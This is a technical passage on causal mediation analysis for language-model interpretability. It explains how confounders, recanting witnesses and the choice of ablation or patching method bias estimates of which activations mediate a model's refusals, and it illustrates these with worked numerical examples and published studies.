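Inverse odds weighting and the regression tests all compare prompts with different activations and attribute the difference in refusals to those activations. The comparison is misleading if something else about the prompts, such as their topic, affects both the activations and the refusals.

Kisbu-Sakarya, MacKinnon and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, list four assumptions behind natural direct and indirect effects:

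1. Nothing unmeasured affects both the treatment and the mediator.
2. Nothing unmeasured affects both the treatment and the outcome.
3. Nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome.
4. The treatment does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

Random assignment or matched prompts take care of the first two. The third is the assumption of no unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding. With $X$ for the measured features of a request, it requires

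$$Y(1,m)\perp M\mid A=1,X,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". In words, among prompts that contain the alarming word and share the features $X$, a prompt's own activation must not predict whether the model would refuse it if every prompt had the activation $m$.

### Recording a variable is not adjusting for it

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding concerns which variables the analysis adjusts for. A researcher can save the whole prompt and every activation, but a confounder that enters neither the treatment model nor the outcome regression still confounds the result as much as if it had never been recorded.

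The confounders come from two places. One is the rest of the prompt, such as its topic, tone and length, which influences both the activations and the refusals. The alarming word cannot change these features. The other is the rest of the network, where activations that vary together with $M$ may be the ones that produce the refusal, and the word can change those. (The random draws that produce an answer also affect refusal, but they happen after the last prompt token, so they cannot influence its activations.)

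Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how misleading the association between a single latent and a model's output can be. In four pairs of models and SAEs, they regressed the log probability of an answer on one latent's activation, then compared the slope with the model's actual response to a small change in that latent. For latents chosen by the size of their slopes, the slope was typically more than 100 times the actual response. They prove that the gap has three parts. The first is an omitted-variable term, which arises because other activations vary along with the latent. The second reflects curvature in the model's response, and the third arises when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it vary together.

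In one example, with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis. Their evaluation groups had at most eleven prompts each, so chance correlations probably explain some of the overall gap. A regression that includes the other latents should do better than these single-latent slopes, but only as far as it can separate latents that vary together.

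### A topic that looks like a mediator

In a new constructed example, half of the requests concern a sensitive topic. The model refuses 70% of those and 10% of the others, whether or not the alarming word is present and whether or not a certain activation is on. Both the word and the topic make the activation more likely to be on, but it has no influence on refusal. With 1,000 prompts in each group, the average counts are:

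| Topic | Activation | Prompts with the word | Refusals among them | Prompts without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 250 | 25 | 450 |
| Ordinary | On | 250 | 25 | 50 |
| Sensitive | Off | 50 | 35 | 250 |
| Sensitive | On | 450 | 315 | 250 |

The refusal rate is 40% with and without the word, so the total effect is zero. The direct and indirect effects are zero too.

An analysis that leaves out the topic sees 300 treated prompts with the activation off, 60 of them refused, and 700 with it on, 340 of them refused. The weights are 700/300 for off and 300/700 for on, so the weighted refusal rate is

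$$\frac{60\times\frac{700}{300}+340\times\frac{300}{700}}{1000}\approx 0.286.$$

Inverse odds weighting therefore gives an indirect effect of 0.400 − 0.286 = +0.114 and a direct effect of −0.114. The word would appear to cause refusals through the activation while preventing just as many in some other way. Using more prompts would reduce the sampling error in these estimates but not the bias.

The error arises because only 50 of the 300 treated prompts with the activation off concern the sensitive topic. Giving these 300 prompts more weight lowers the share of prompts on that topic from 50% to 31%, which in turn lowers the refusal rate.

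Calculating the weights separately for each topic removes the error. The weights become 1.8 (off) and 0.2 (on) for ordinary requests, and 5 (off) and 5/9 (on) for sensitive ones. The weighted refusals then total 45 + 5 + 175 + 175 = 400, and both effects are zero. The correction lowers the effective sample size from about 568 to 453.

### The adjustment dilemma

Topic is only one feature of a request, but adjusting for the entire text makes overlap fail completely if the word changes the activations at all. When $X$ is the whole request, the activations at the last prompt token are a fixed function of the prompt, $M=g(A,X)$. All treated prompts with the same request therefore have the same value of $M$, which differs from the untreated value, so none of them can stand in for $M(0)$.

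Adjusting for only some features $C$ restores some variation in the activation, but among treated prompts with the same $C$, that variation comes entirely from the remaining features $R$. The assumption holds if $R$ influences refusal only through $M$, which is unlikely when $M$ is one attention head or a few latents. A change of wording that affects one head will usually affect many other components too.

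Adjusting for only part of the confounding can make the bias worse. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (Dalal, Horng and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear regression results can become more sensitive to the remaining confounding when the measured stand-ins for a confounder are strongly associated with the exposure. In the paper's analysis of smoking and lung cancer, smoking became more closely tied to social and economic position over time, so the more recent data are more sensitive to unmeasured confounding.

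In the link between activation and refusal, the activation is the exposure. In a constructed example, an activation is the sum of two independent features of the request, $M=C+R$, with variances of 9 and 1. A refusal score equals $R$, so the activation has no effect on it. Regressing the score on $M$ alone gives a slope of 1/10. If the regression also includes $C$, the only variation left in $M$ comes from $R$, and the slope becomes 1.

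It is therefore best to adjust for features that predict refusal and to leave out those that predict only the activation. One candidate is the model's refusal rate on the same request without the alarming word, because the word cannot affect that rate. In the example with two topics, the rate is 10% for one topic and 70% for the other, so it identifies the topic exactly. It works less well if the activation also affects refusals without the word, because different combinations of topic and activation can then produce the same rate.

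The request can also be compressed automatically. *MediEncoder* (Bo, Mukherjee and Ghassami, 2026) trains a neural network to summarise many covariates and many mediators in a few numbers each. Part of the training objective rewards summaries in which the treatment and covariates predict the mediators well. This suits biological data, where the mediators also vary for other reasons. In a language model, a summary of the prompt that predicts the activations better leaves less variation for estimating their effect.

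A researcher with matched pairs could instead compare the change in refusal with the change in the activation for each request. This removes confounding by any topic that adds the same amount to the refusal rate with and without the word, but anything the word itself changes can still confound the comparison.

### Confounders that the word changes

Suppose that the alarming word changes an activation $L$ in an early layer, and that $L$ influences the chosen activation $M$ in a later layer and also influences refusal by a route that bypasses $M$. $L$ is then a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, which violates the fourth assumption. The first token of the answer caused the same problem for activations taken later in the answer. As in that case, the problem remains whether we ignore $L$ or compare only prompts with the same $L$.

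Skip connections create such confounders throughout a transformer. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) explains that these connections let data flow directly from any layer to any later one, so a network resembles a collection of many paths. A head in layer 10 can read what a head in layer 3 adds to the residual stream, and every later layer can also read it directly. Nearly every upstream component that responds to the word is therefore a potential confounder of this kind.

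Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a "recanting witness", because it has to tell two different stories. Written out in full, the outcome of interest is

$$Y(1,M(0))=Y\big(1,\,L(1),\,M(0,L(0))\big).$$

$L$ takes its value with the word, $L(1)$, on the route that bypasses $M$, and its value without the word, $L(0)$, on the route into $M$. The average outcome therefore depends on which values of $L(0)$ and $L(1)$ occur together for the same request, but we can observe only one of them in each ordinary run.

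Two constructed networks, based on the proof by Avin and colleagues, show why this matters. Each processes the same 300 requests:

| $L$ without the word | $L$ with the word | Requests in network 1 | Requests in network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 200 | 100 |
| On | Off | 100 | 0 |
| On | On | 0 | 100 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 100 |

In both networks, $L$ is on for 100 requests without the word and 200 with it. Suppose $M$ copies $L$, and each network refuses only when both are on. Both networks refuse 100 requests without the word and 200 with it. But if $M$ keeps the value it has without the word while the word is present, network 1 refuses no requests and network 2 refuses 100. The indirect effect is 67 percentage points in network 1 and 33 in network 2.

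If a researcher assigns the word at random and sees only the totals, the two networks look identical. Avin and colleagues prove that, in general, a researcher could not distinguish such cases even by running a separate experiment on every variable. The effect can still be identified if all the relationships are linear, and the linear methods for correlated mediators rely on this.

This problem is closely related to the adjustment dilemma. For activations at the last prompt token, the full request determines both $L(0)$ and $L(1)$, so adjusting for all of it would remove the confounding. If an analysis has to adjust for less, $L$ can still vary among requests that the analysis treats as alike.

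Another option is to make $L$ part of the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes treating several variables as a block, so that the indirect effect includes every route through at least one of them. In a transformer, the block would have to include more and more upstream components. Its values would soon be enough to identify the prompt, and eventually the whole effect would pass through it by construction.

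### Antibiotics in the leukaemia study

Zhang and colleagues faced this kind of confounder, because doctors prescribe broad-spectrum antibiotics as a result of the chemotherapy. The study enrolled 97 adults and collected 566 stool samples, about one every four days per patient. The researchers analysed the 70 patients who had a sample taken during treatment, using each patient's last sample before infection or, if the patient had no infection, the last available.

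| | Intensive course | Gentler course |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 46 | 24 |
| Received broad-spectrum antibiotics | 39 | 14 |
| Developed an infection | 15 (33%) | 8 (33%) |

Because of the antibiotics, the researchers estimated the interventional indirect effect, which uses random draws of the mediators. An earlier weighting formula for this effect required a model of how all 134 genera vary together. Theirs needs models only for variables with two values: treatment, antibiotics and infection. In the notation used here, with $L$ for antibiotics and $X$ for age and sex, the effect is the difference between two averages. The first estimates the infection risk under intensive treatment with bacteria drawn from similar patients on the same treatment:

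$$E\left[\frac{A\,Y}{P(A=1\mid X)}\cdot\frac{P(L\mid A=1,X)}{P(L\mid A=1,M,X)}\right].$$

The second fraction gives less weight to combinations of bacteria and antibiotic use that occur together unusually often. This breaks the link between them, as a random draw of the bacteria would. The other average estimates the risk under intensive treatment with bacteria drawn from similar patients on the gentler course:

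$$E\left[\frac{(1-A)\,Y}{P(A=0\mid X)}\cdot\frac{E[Y\mid A=1,L,M,X]}{E[Y\mid A=0,L,M,X]}\cdot\frac{P(L\mid A=1,X)}{P(L\mid A=0,M,X)}\right].$$

It starts with patients on the gentler course because they have the right bacteria. The second fraction converts their infection risk to what it would be under the intensive course, and the third corrects for antibiotic use.

The researchers estimated the infection model by logistic regression with a penalty that removed all but 11 genera. They used ordinary logistic regression to model treatment and to predict antibiotic use from treatment, age and sex. To predict antibiotic use from those variables and the bacteria, they averaged the predictions of several neural networks. The confidence intervals come from 400 bootstrap samples.

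They also ran simulations modelled on the leukaemia data, with 500 datasets per setting. The table shows the settings in which chemotherapy affects antibiotic use and has its strongest effect on the bacteria. To measure false positives, they simulated bacteria with no influence on infection, and to measure power, they set the true indirect effect to 24 percentage points. The tests had a nominal error rate of 5%.

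| Method | False positives, 70 patients | False positives, 200 patients | Power, 70 patients | Power, 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New estimator | 4% | 7% | 42% | 88% |
| Similar weighting that ignores antibiotics | 21% | 92% | 37% | 78% |
| Existing method for compositional data | 98% | 98% | 19% | 6% |

Ignoring the confounder became more harmful as the sample grew, because the bias stayed while the noise shrank. The new estimator's false positive rate also rose, reaching 8.6% in one setting with 200 patients, so it still has some bias.

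In the real data, only the new estimator gave a significant indirect effect, of 40 points. Its direct effect was −6 points (−21 to 8). The version that ignores antibiotics gave an indirect effect of 25 points (−15 to 65), and the existing method gave 2 points (−25 to 26). The main conclusion did not change when the researchers replaced zero counts with different small values or used other log-ratio transformations.

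The raw infection rates were about 33% in both groups, but after adjustment for age and sex, the estimated total effect of chemotherapy was 23.5 points (−8 to 55). The whole apparent effect therefore comes from adjusting for two covariates in a sample of 70 patients, which is a reason for caution. The interval for the indirect effect is also so wide that only an estimate above about 33 points could have been significant, so a significant estimate is likely to be too large. Zhang and colleagues do not treat the 11 genera as proven individual mediators, and note that some bacteria may be treatment-induced confounders for others.

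### When the confounder is an activation vector

The leukaemia estimator depends on $L$ being a single yes-or-no variable, which makes estimating $P(L\mid A,M,X)$ an ordinary prediction problem. If $L$ is instead the residual stream in an earlier layer, it has thousands of continuous coordinates, but a researcher could still estimate the ratio $P(L\mid A,X)/P(L\mid A,M,X)$ by training a classifier to tell real pairs of $L$ and $M$ from mismatched ones.

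The method requires that treated cases with the same $L$ can have many different values of $M$. For example, patients with the same antibiotic use had very different gut bacteria. In a transformer, the complete state of an earlier layer determines the activations in the next one, so each value of $L$ allows only one value of $M$, and better software would not change this. Replacing $L$ with a short summary restores some variation, but the parts of $L$ that the summary leaves out then confound the result.

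The estimator suits a case with one dominant yes-or-no confounder. For example, a model might write out its reasoning before answering, and the alarming word might make it more likely to mention a safety rule in that reasoning. $L$ could be whether the model mentions a rule, and $M$ could be the activations at the end of the reasoning. The formula would adjust for $L$ but not for other differences in the reasoning. It also divides by the untreated refusal rate, so it becomes unstable if the model almost never refuses without mentioning a rule. The result would still be a random-draw effect, which can differ from zero even when no request has an indirect effect.

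### How strong the confounding would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how much unmeasured confounding it would take to change a conclusion. *MediPFN* (2026) gives a simple limit for a yes-or-no confounder when the treatment is random:

$$|\text{bias}|\le G\times D.$$

$G$ is the largest difference the confounder makes to the outcome when treatment and mediator are fixed. $D$ is the largest difference in how common the confounder is between treated and untreated cases with the same mediator value.

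In the example with two topics, $G$ is 0.6. When the activation is on, 64% of prompts with the word and 83% of prompts without it concern the sensitive topic. The shares differ even though the word is independent of the topic, because the word can turn the activation on by itself, whereas without the word the topic is more often responsible. When the activation is off, the shares are 17% and 36%. $D$ is therefore 0.190, and the limit of 0.6 × 0.190 = 0.114 equals the actual error.

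For the earlier indirect effect of 26 points, suppose that an omitted feature could change the refusal rate by at most 60 points. The feature could then explain the whole effect only if, among prompts with the same activation, the share that have the feature differed by at least 43 points between the two groups. A researcher could compare this difference with the differences in measured features such as topic. In the simulations for *MediPFN*, $G$ and $D$ came from the equations that generated the data, but in a real study the researcher has to judge their values.

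Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, also assume a randomised treatment, but allow the confounding to vary with the mediator's value. Let $\Delta(m)$ be the error from judging a whole treatment group by its members with mediator value $m$. They prove that

$$|\Delta(m)|\le\sqrt{v(\gamma-1)}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance in outcome rates that the confounder produces, and $\gamma$ is the largest factor by which any value of the confounder is more common among prompts with a particular mediator value than in the whole group. Among treated prompts in the example, $v$ is 0.09. Ordinary topics make up 50% of these prompts but 83% of those with the activation off, so $\gamma$ is 1.67. The limit is then 0.245, and the actual error is 0.20.

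The final estimate needs such a correction for both the treated and the untreated group. The worst cases add up to a possible error of 41 points in either direction, compared with 11 from $G\times D$. Ohnishi and Li's method doesn't require a direct guess about how the confounder differs between the two groups, but here that makes the range much wider.

A third approach uses the correlation $\rho$ between the parts of the mediator and the outcome that the model does not explain. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) extends this approach to many mediators by combining them into a single index. In simulations with $\rho$ between −0.9 and 0.9, two versions of the adjustment reduced the bias, but they used the true $\rho$, which a researcher would not know.

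Switching to another estimator does not make up for failing to measure the confounders. Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues compared five methods, including regression, inverse propensity weighting and a doubly robust method, and all five gave biased estimates when the analysis left out confounders that the treatment had affected.

### Networks without a bypass

A network's designer can also make the third assumption true. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adds a new output stage to an existing network. This stage converts the network's last hidden layer into one vector for each named concept, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft, and computes the output from these vectors alone. The input can affect the output only through the concepts, so nothing outside them can confound their joint effect on the output.

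The joint effect is then 100% by construction, as it is for a complete layer of a transformer. The effect must still be divided among the concepts, which can occur together. Rountree and colleagues therefore train the network so that absent concepts have no influence and the contributions of present concepts add up. They tested the method on aircraft control, a driving game and photographs of birds, but not on a language model. They also measure the effects in the new output stage, not in the original network, so rebuilding a language model this way would not explain why the original model refuses.

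### Stating the assumptions

The medical study *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* shows how to report assumptions that may fail. It lists all four confounding conditions and says that the patient's first recorded heart rhythm violates the last one, because bystanders had already begun compressions, which might have changed the rhythm. It therefore presents the estimates that adjust for rhythm as a conservative lower bound.

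Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should be equally explicit. They audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed the assumptions partially, and four did not state them. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed.

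A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The first audit relied on one coder and a deliberately chosen sample. The two audits are therefore weak evidence about the field, but the recommendation doesn't depend on how common the omission is. For a weighting-based test on activations, the most important items to report would be the request features that the analysis adjusts for and the upstream activations that it leaves out.

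### Running the missing combination

Weighting needs the confounding assumptions because it treats different requests with similar activations as substitutes for one another. Patching takes $M(0)$ from the same request, so it needs no substitutes. Ban and colleagues computed $Y(1,M(0))$ by patching single neurons and groups of neurons, replacing their values at all input tokens simultaneously.

The topic cannot confound this comparison, because it is the same in both runs. In the example with two topics, patching the activation leaves the refusal rate at 40%, so the indirect effect is correctly zero. A recanting witness $L$ does not prevent the comparison either, because $L$ keeps its treated value on the routes around $M$, while the saved $M(0)$ reflects the untreated value of $L$. Patching would therefore produce no refusals in network 1 and 100 in network 2, although their ordinary refusal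 rates are identical.

In studies of people, the assumption that links $Y(1,m)$ to $M(0)$ is especially contentious. Miles points out that no experiment can enforce or refute it, because nobody can observe the same person under both treatments. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids combining values from both treatments by reframing mediation as a question that future randomised trials could test. Its answers are closely tied to the usual ones unless there is a recanting witness. This reframing isn't necessary for a language model.

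A confounded statistical test is still useful for choosing which activations to patch, although it will select some that only encode the topic, which wastes patching runs, and may miss some real mediators. Patching then replaces the assumptions about confounding with the assumption that inserting an activation has the same result as the activation taking that value naturally.

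## What it means to set an activation to a value

The assumption that an inserted activation acts like a naturally occurring one is a form of consistency. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, divide consistency into two parts: the treatment has no hidden versions, and the outcome is the same whether the treatment occurs naturally or is set by an intervention. Epidemiologists have long argued about what consistency requires, and much of that debate has been about obesity.

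### The dispute over obesity

Many studies have estimated that obesity strongly raises mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that these studies violate consistency because they do not specify how a person's body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) would change. The same person might reach a BMI of 22 through diet or through exercise and live longer after one than after the other, so their lifespan at a BMI of 22 has no single value.

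VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, add the version to the notation. $Y(a,k)$ is the outcome under treatment $a$ in version $k$, such as surgery by surgeon $k$. Researchers can ignore the versions if

$$Y(a,k)=Y(a,k')$$

for every patient and every pair of surgeons. This may be true for one outcome and false for another. If the surgeon does matter, surgery still has an overall effect, in which each patient gets the surgeon they would ordinarily have had. But that effect is an average over one particular mix of surgeons, and a hospital with a different mix could see a different result.

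Other researchers reject the idea that a cause needs a specified intervention. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, distinguishes the effects of a state from the effects of the means used to produce it. On his account, the effect of obesity is what would follow from an ideal, minimal change that sets obesity to a value and leaves everything else intact. The side effects of a diet are effects of the diet, not of the change in obesity. Similarly, nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that if causes are restricted to those with feasible interventions, what counts as a cause depends on technology. Doctors, for example, regarded high cholesterol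 as a cause of heart disease long before they had statins to lower it.

*Estimating the causal effects of income on health* gives more practical advice. Arguably no exposure in epidemiology strictly satisfies consistency, so researchers should state which kinds of exposure their estimate mixes together. The same advice applies to language models, where researchers can state this much more exactly.

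### An exact intervention with a vague description

An experimenter can carry out Pearl's ideal change in a network, whereas for a patient it is a thought experiment. The instruction "Set the output of head 5 in layer 12 at the last prompt token to this vector" specifies the change completely. Everything upstream of the head stays as it was, and the network recomputes everything downstream. In an appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) proposes that an intervention is well defined if each individual has a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes, under it. A patch meets this standard because the same prompt and the same vector always produce the same probabilities, apart from rounding error.

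The later layers compute only from the values they receive, so how an activation got its value doesn't affect their output. Patching an activation with the value it already has must therefore leave the model's output unchanged. This narrow form of consistency holds by construction, and a run that violates it has a bug.

The difficulty returns when the description is less exact than the patch. "If this activation had been lower" leaves open how much lower, and what else would have changed. A summary of several activations raises the same problem as BMI. In a constructed example, a harmfulness score is the average of two activations, both of which are 3, and refusal depends only on the first. An experimenter can lower the score to 1 by setting both activations to 1, which affects refusal, or by leaving the first at 3 and setting the second to −1, which does not. Most experimenters would move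 both activations equally, since that is the smallest change that lowers the score to 1, but it is only one of many ways to do so.

Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, adds the condition that the intervention must also be a suitable means of identifying the effect of interest. A patch can be exact and still fail this condition if it measures a different effect from the one the researcher is studying.

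### Zeroing, averaging, swapping and steering

Researchers "remove" or change an activation in several ways. The table describes each as a change to a run on a request that contains the alarming word. In the table, $m$ is a constant and $M(0)$ is the activation the same request would have without the word.

| Intervention | New value of the activation | What the change in refusals measures |
|---|---|---|
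| Zero ablation | 0 | The effect of complete removal |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a reference set of prompts | The effect of removing whatever is specific to the prompt |
| Random resampling | Its value on a randomly chosen prompt | The random-draw indirect effect, if the prompts lack the word |
| Paired swap | $M(0)$ | The indirect effect, $E[Y(1)]-E[Y(1,M(0))]$ |
| Steering | Its own value plus $\alpha v$, for a chosen vector $v$ and strength $\alpha$ | The effect of a shift of that size and direction |
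| Optimal ablation | The constant that minimises the model's loss | What no constant can replace |
| Gaussian noise | Random values from a normal distribution | Sensitivity to disruption |

Papers use these names differently. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), "resample ablation" means a paired swap, and "Gaussian noising" means adding noise to the input embeddings. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), resampling means a random draw from other prompts and positions, and Gaussian noise replaces the activation.

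Setting an activation to a constant produces $Y(1,M(0))$ only when the constant equals the activation's value without the word, $M(0)$. If the experimenter fixes the activation at $m$ both with and without the word, the difference $E[Y(1,m)]-E[Y(0,m)]$ is a controlled direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect does not generally give an indirect effect, because the word's remaining influence can depend on $m$.

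*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over prompts and a part specific to each prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the second. The paper still uses zero ablation because mean ablation hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads compared with having them removed completely.

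A constructed example shows how much the answers can differ. Half of 1,000 requests are everyday ones, for which an activation is 1 without the alarming word and 3 with it. The other half are technical, for which the activation is 3 without the word and 5 with it. When the word is present, the model refuses an everyday request if the activation is above 1.5 and a technical one if it is above 4. The activation never naturally falls below 1, and setting it to 0 makes the model write garbled text.

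| Change to the runs with the word | Everyday requests | Technical requests | Refusals | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 1,000 | – |
| Paired swap | 1 | 3 | 0 | 100 points |
| Steering by −2, the average change | 1 | 3 | 0 | 100 points |
| Random value from prompts without the word | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 250 | 75 points |
| Mean of prompts without the word | 2 | 2 | 500 | 50 points |
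| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 points |

Steering agrees with the paired swap here only because the word raises the activation by exactly 2 on every request. Zero ablation gives the right figure by accident, because it produces garbled text, which does not count as a refusal. Setting the activation to its mean fails because the mean, 2, is not a typical value for either kind of request.

Swapping an activation and zeroing it can give different results even in a simple additive network. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) considers components that each add $\beta\alpha$ to a score, where $\alpha$ depends on the prompt. In the notation used here, a swap changes the score by $\beta(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)$ and zeroing changes it by $-\beta\alpha_1$. Suppose two heads each add 1 to a refusal score when the prompt contains the word and −2 when it doesn't, and the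 model refuses when the total is positive. With the word, the total is 2, so the model refuses. Swapping either head lowers the total to −1, so the model answers. Zeroing either head lowers it only to 1, so the model still refuses. A researcher who relied on zero ablation might conclude that each head is dispensable, or that the other head had compensated for it, although neither head compensates for the other in this network.

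### How much the choice matters in real models

Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, with standard deviations of about 6. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first feed-forward network of GPT-2 small ranked as the most important component for recalling facts, whether its activations were swapped, set to zero or set to their mean.

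*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) helps explain when zero and mean ablation disagree. The study ablated the 1% of units most responsive to each of many grammatical phenomena and measured the drop in accuracy. Across phenomena, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models have average activations very close to zero, so the two interventions insert almost the same number. GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero. Much of the research on patching methods uses GPT-2, so that research may overstate how much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters in other models.

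A high correlation does not make an intervention informative. In the same study, mean-ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units.

The choice of replacement value can also affect which components a search finds. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one, and checked how well the ranking picked out backup heads. The area under the curve, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with random resampling, 0.70 with Gaussian noise and 0.75 with means. A method that ablates heads in combination scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well when tested with paired swaps did much worse when tested with zero ablation.

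For a mediation study, the paired swap should be the main analysis because it is the only one of these interventions whose outcome is defined as $Y(1,M(0))$. The others are useful for checking whether the conclusion depends on the replacement value.

### Editing an SAE latent

An experimenter cannot set an SAE latent directly, because the language model does not compute it. The edit has to go through the activation vector $x$, which the SAE reconstructs imperfectly:

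$$x=b+\sum_j f_jd_j+\varepsilon.$$

The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the latents miss. To change latent $j$ from $f_j$ to $f_j'$, an experimenter can keep the error or drop it:

$$x'_{\text{keep}}=x+(f_j'-f_j)\,d_j,\qquad x'_{\text{drop}}=x'_{\text{keep}}-\varepsilon.$$

In a constructed example, a refusal score is 2.0 with the original vector and 1.4 with its reconstruction, and one latent contributes 0.5. Setting that latent to zero gives 1.5 if the experimenter keeps the reconstruction error and 0.9 if they drop it. Comparing 0.9 with the original 2.0 makes the latent's effect look like 1.1, more than twice its true size. The experimenter can avoid this by keeping the error, or by comparing the edited run with one that uses the unedited reconstruction.

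The error also matters in a paired swap. The difference between the vectors with and without the word is

$$x(1)-x(0)=\sum_j\big[f_j(1)-f_j(0)\big]d_j+\big[\varepsilon(1)-\varepsilon(0)\big].$$

Swapping every latent while keeping the treated run's error therefore does not restore $x(0)$. Any influence of the word on the error counts as part of the direct effect, even though it passes through the same layer. We can treat the error as one more mediator and swap it separately.

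The effect of an edit also depends on the direction $d_j$. If a later component reads the vector through a linear score $w^\top x$, changing the latent by $\Delta f$ changes the score by $\Delta f\,(w^\top d_j)$. Latent directions overlap, so the edit also moves the vector along the directions of other latents. If $d_j$ and $d_k$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, lowering latent $j$ by 5 moves the vector by −1.5 along $d_k$. A second SAE for the same layer might give a similar latent a different direction, and the same edit would then have a different effect. "Setting the weapons latent to zero" therefore describes a specific intervention only if the SAE is also specified. Lin and Liu note that claims about latents assume the SAE has recovered the features the model actually uses. They cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one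 trained on the same data.

### Leaving the set of natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, ask whether patched states resemble anything the model produces by itself. Their basic argument is geometric. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r,r)$, at a distance of

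$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=r\sqrt2,$$

which is outside the disc.

They then prove which sets never have this problem. If patching any coordinates between any two natural states always gives another natural state, the set of natural states must contain every combination of individually natural values. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural state with the first value and patching in each remaining value from a natural state that has it, since every step gives another natural state. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. A ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box fails the condition.

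The theorem shows that some patch leaves the set, not that most patches do or that they go far. Membership in the set is also too strict a test for a language model. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are separate points, and nearly every patch will miss them. It is more useful to ask how far a patched state is from natural ones and whether that distance affects the conclusion.

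Grant and colleagues measured this distance for three methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the average difference between two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions.
- **SAE reconstruction** replaces a vector with the SAE's version of it. They used 2,000 vectors from layer 25 of the same model and changed no latents, so the whole divergence came from dropping the reconstruction error.
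- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns new axes on which a block of coordinates carries a chosen variable, then swaps that block between runs. They tested a version called Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger between natural and patched states than between two sets of natural states. They stress that this does not invalidate the methods, because a divergence can be harmless.

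### Harmless and harmful divergence

If the next step of the network multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds a stray component $v$ with $Wv=0$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$ and the stray component changes nothing. Divergence also doesn't affect the output if the patch gives a coordinate an unusual size but the right sign, and later layers respond only to the sign. But a stray component that cancels out at the end may still mislead a researcher who draws conclusions about the layers in between.

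Harmful divergence, which Grant and colleagues call "pernicious", activates a pathway that is inactive in natural runs. They construct a network with three hidden units that chooses class A if any unit is active and class B otherwise. The third unit is inactive for all natural states. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state makes the network choose class A. For one of the two class B states, however, only the third unit becomes active, so the patch produces the expected answer through a pathway the network never uses in natural runs.

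Grant and colleagues check whether divergence caused the switch by moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. The network then no longer classifies the state as A, and they conclude that divergence was the cause. This check is weaker than it appears, because the nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two class A states, which the network assigns to class B. The check also cancels the switch for the other class B state, where the patch worked through a unit that natural class A states use. An average of natural states is not necessarily natural, which is also a reason for caution with mean ablation.

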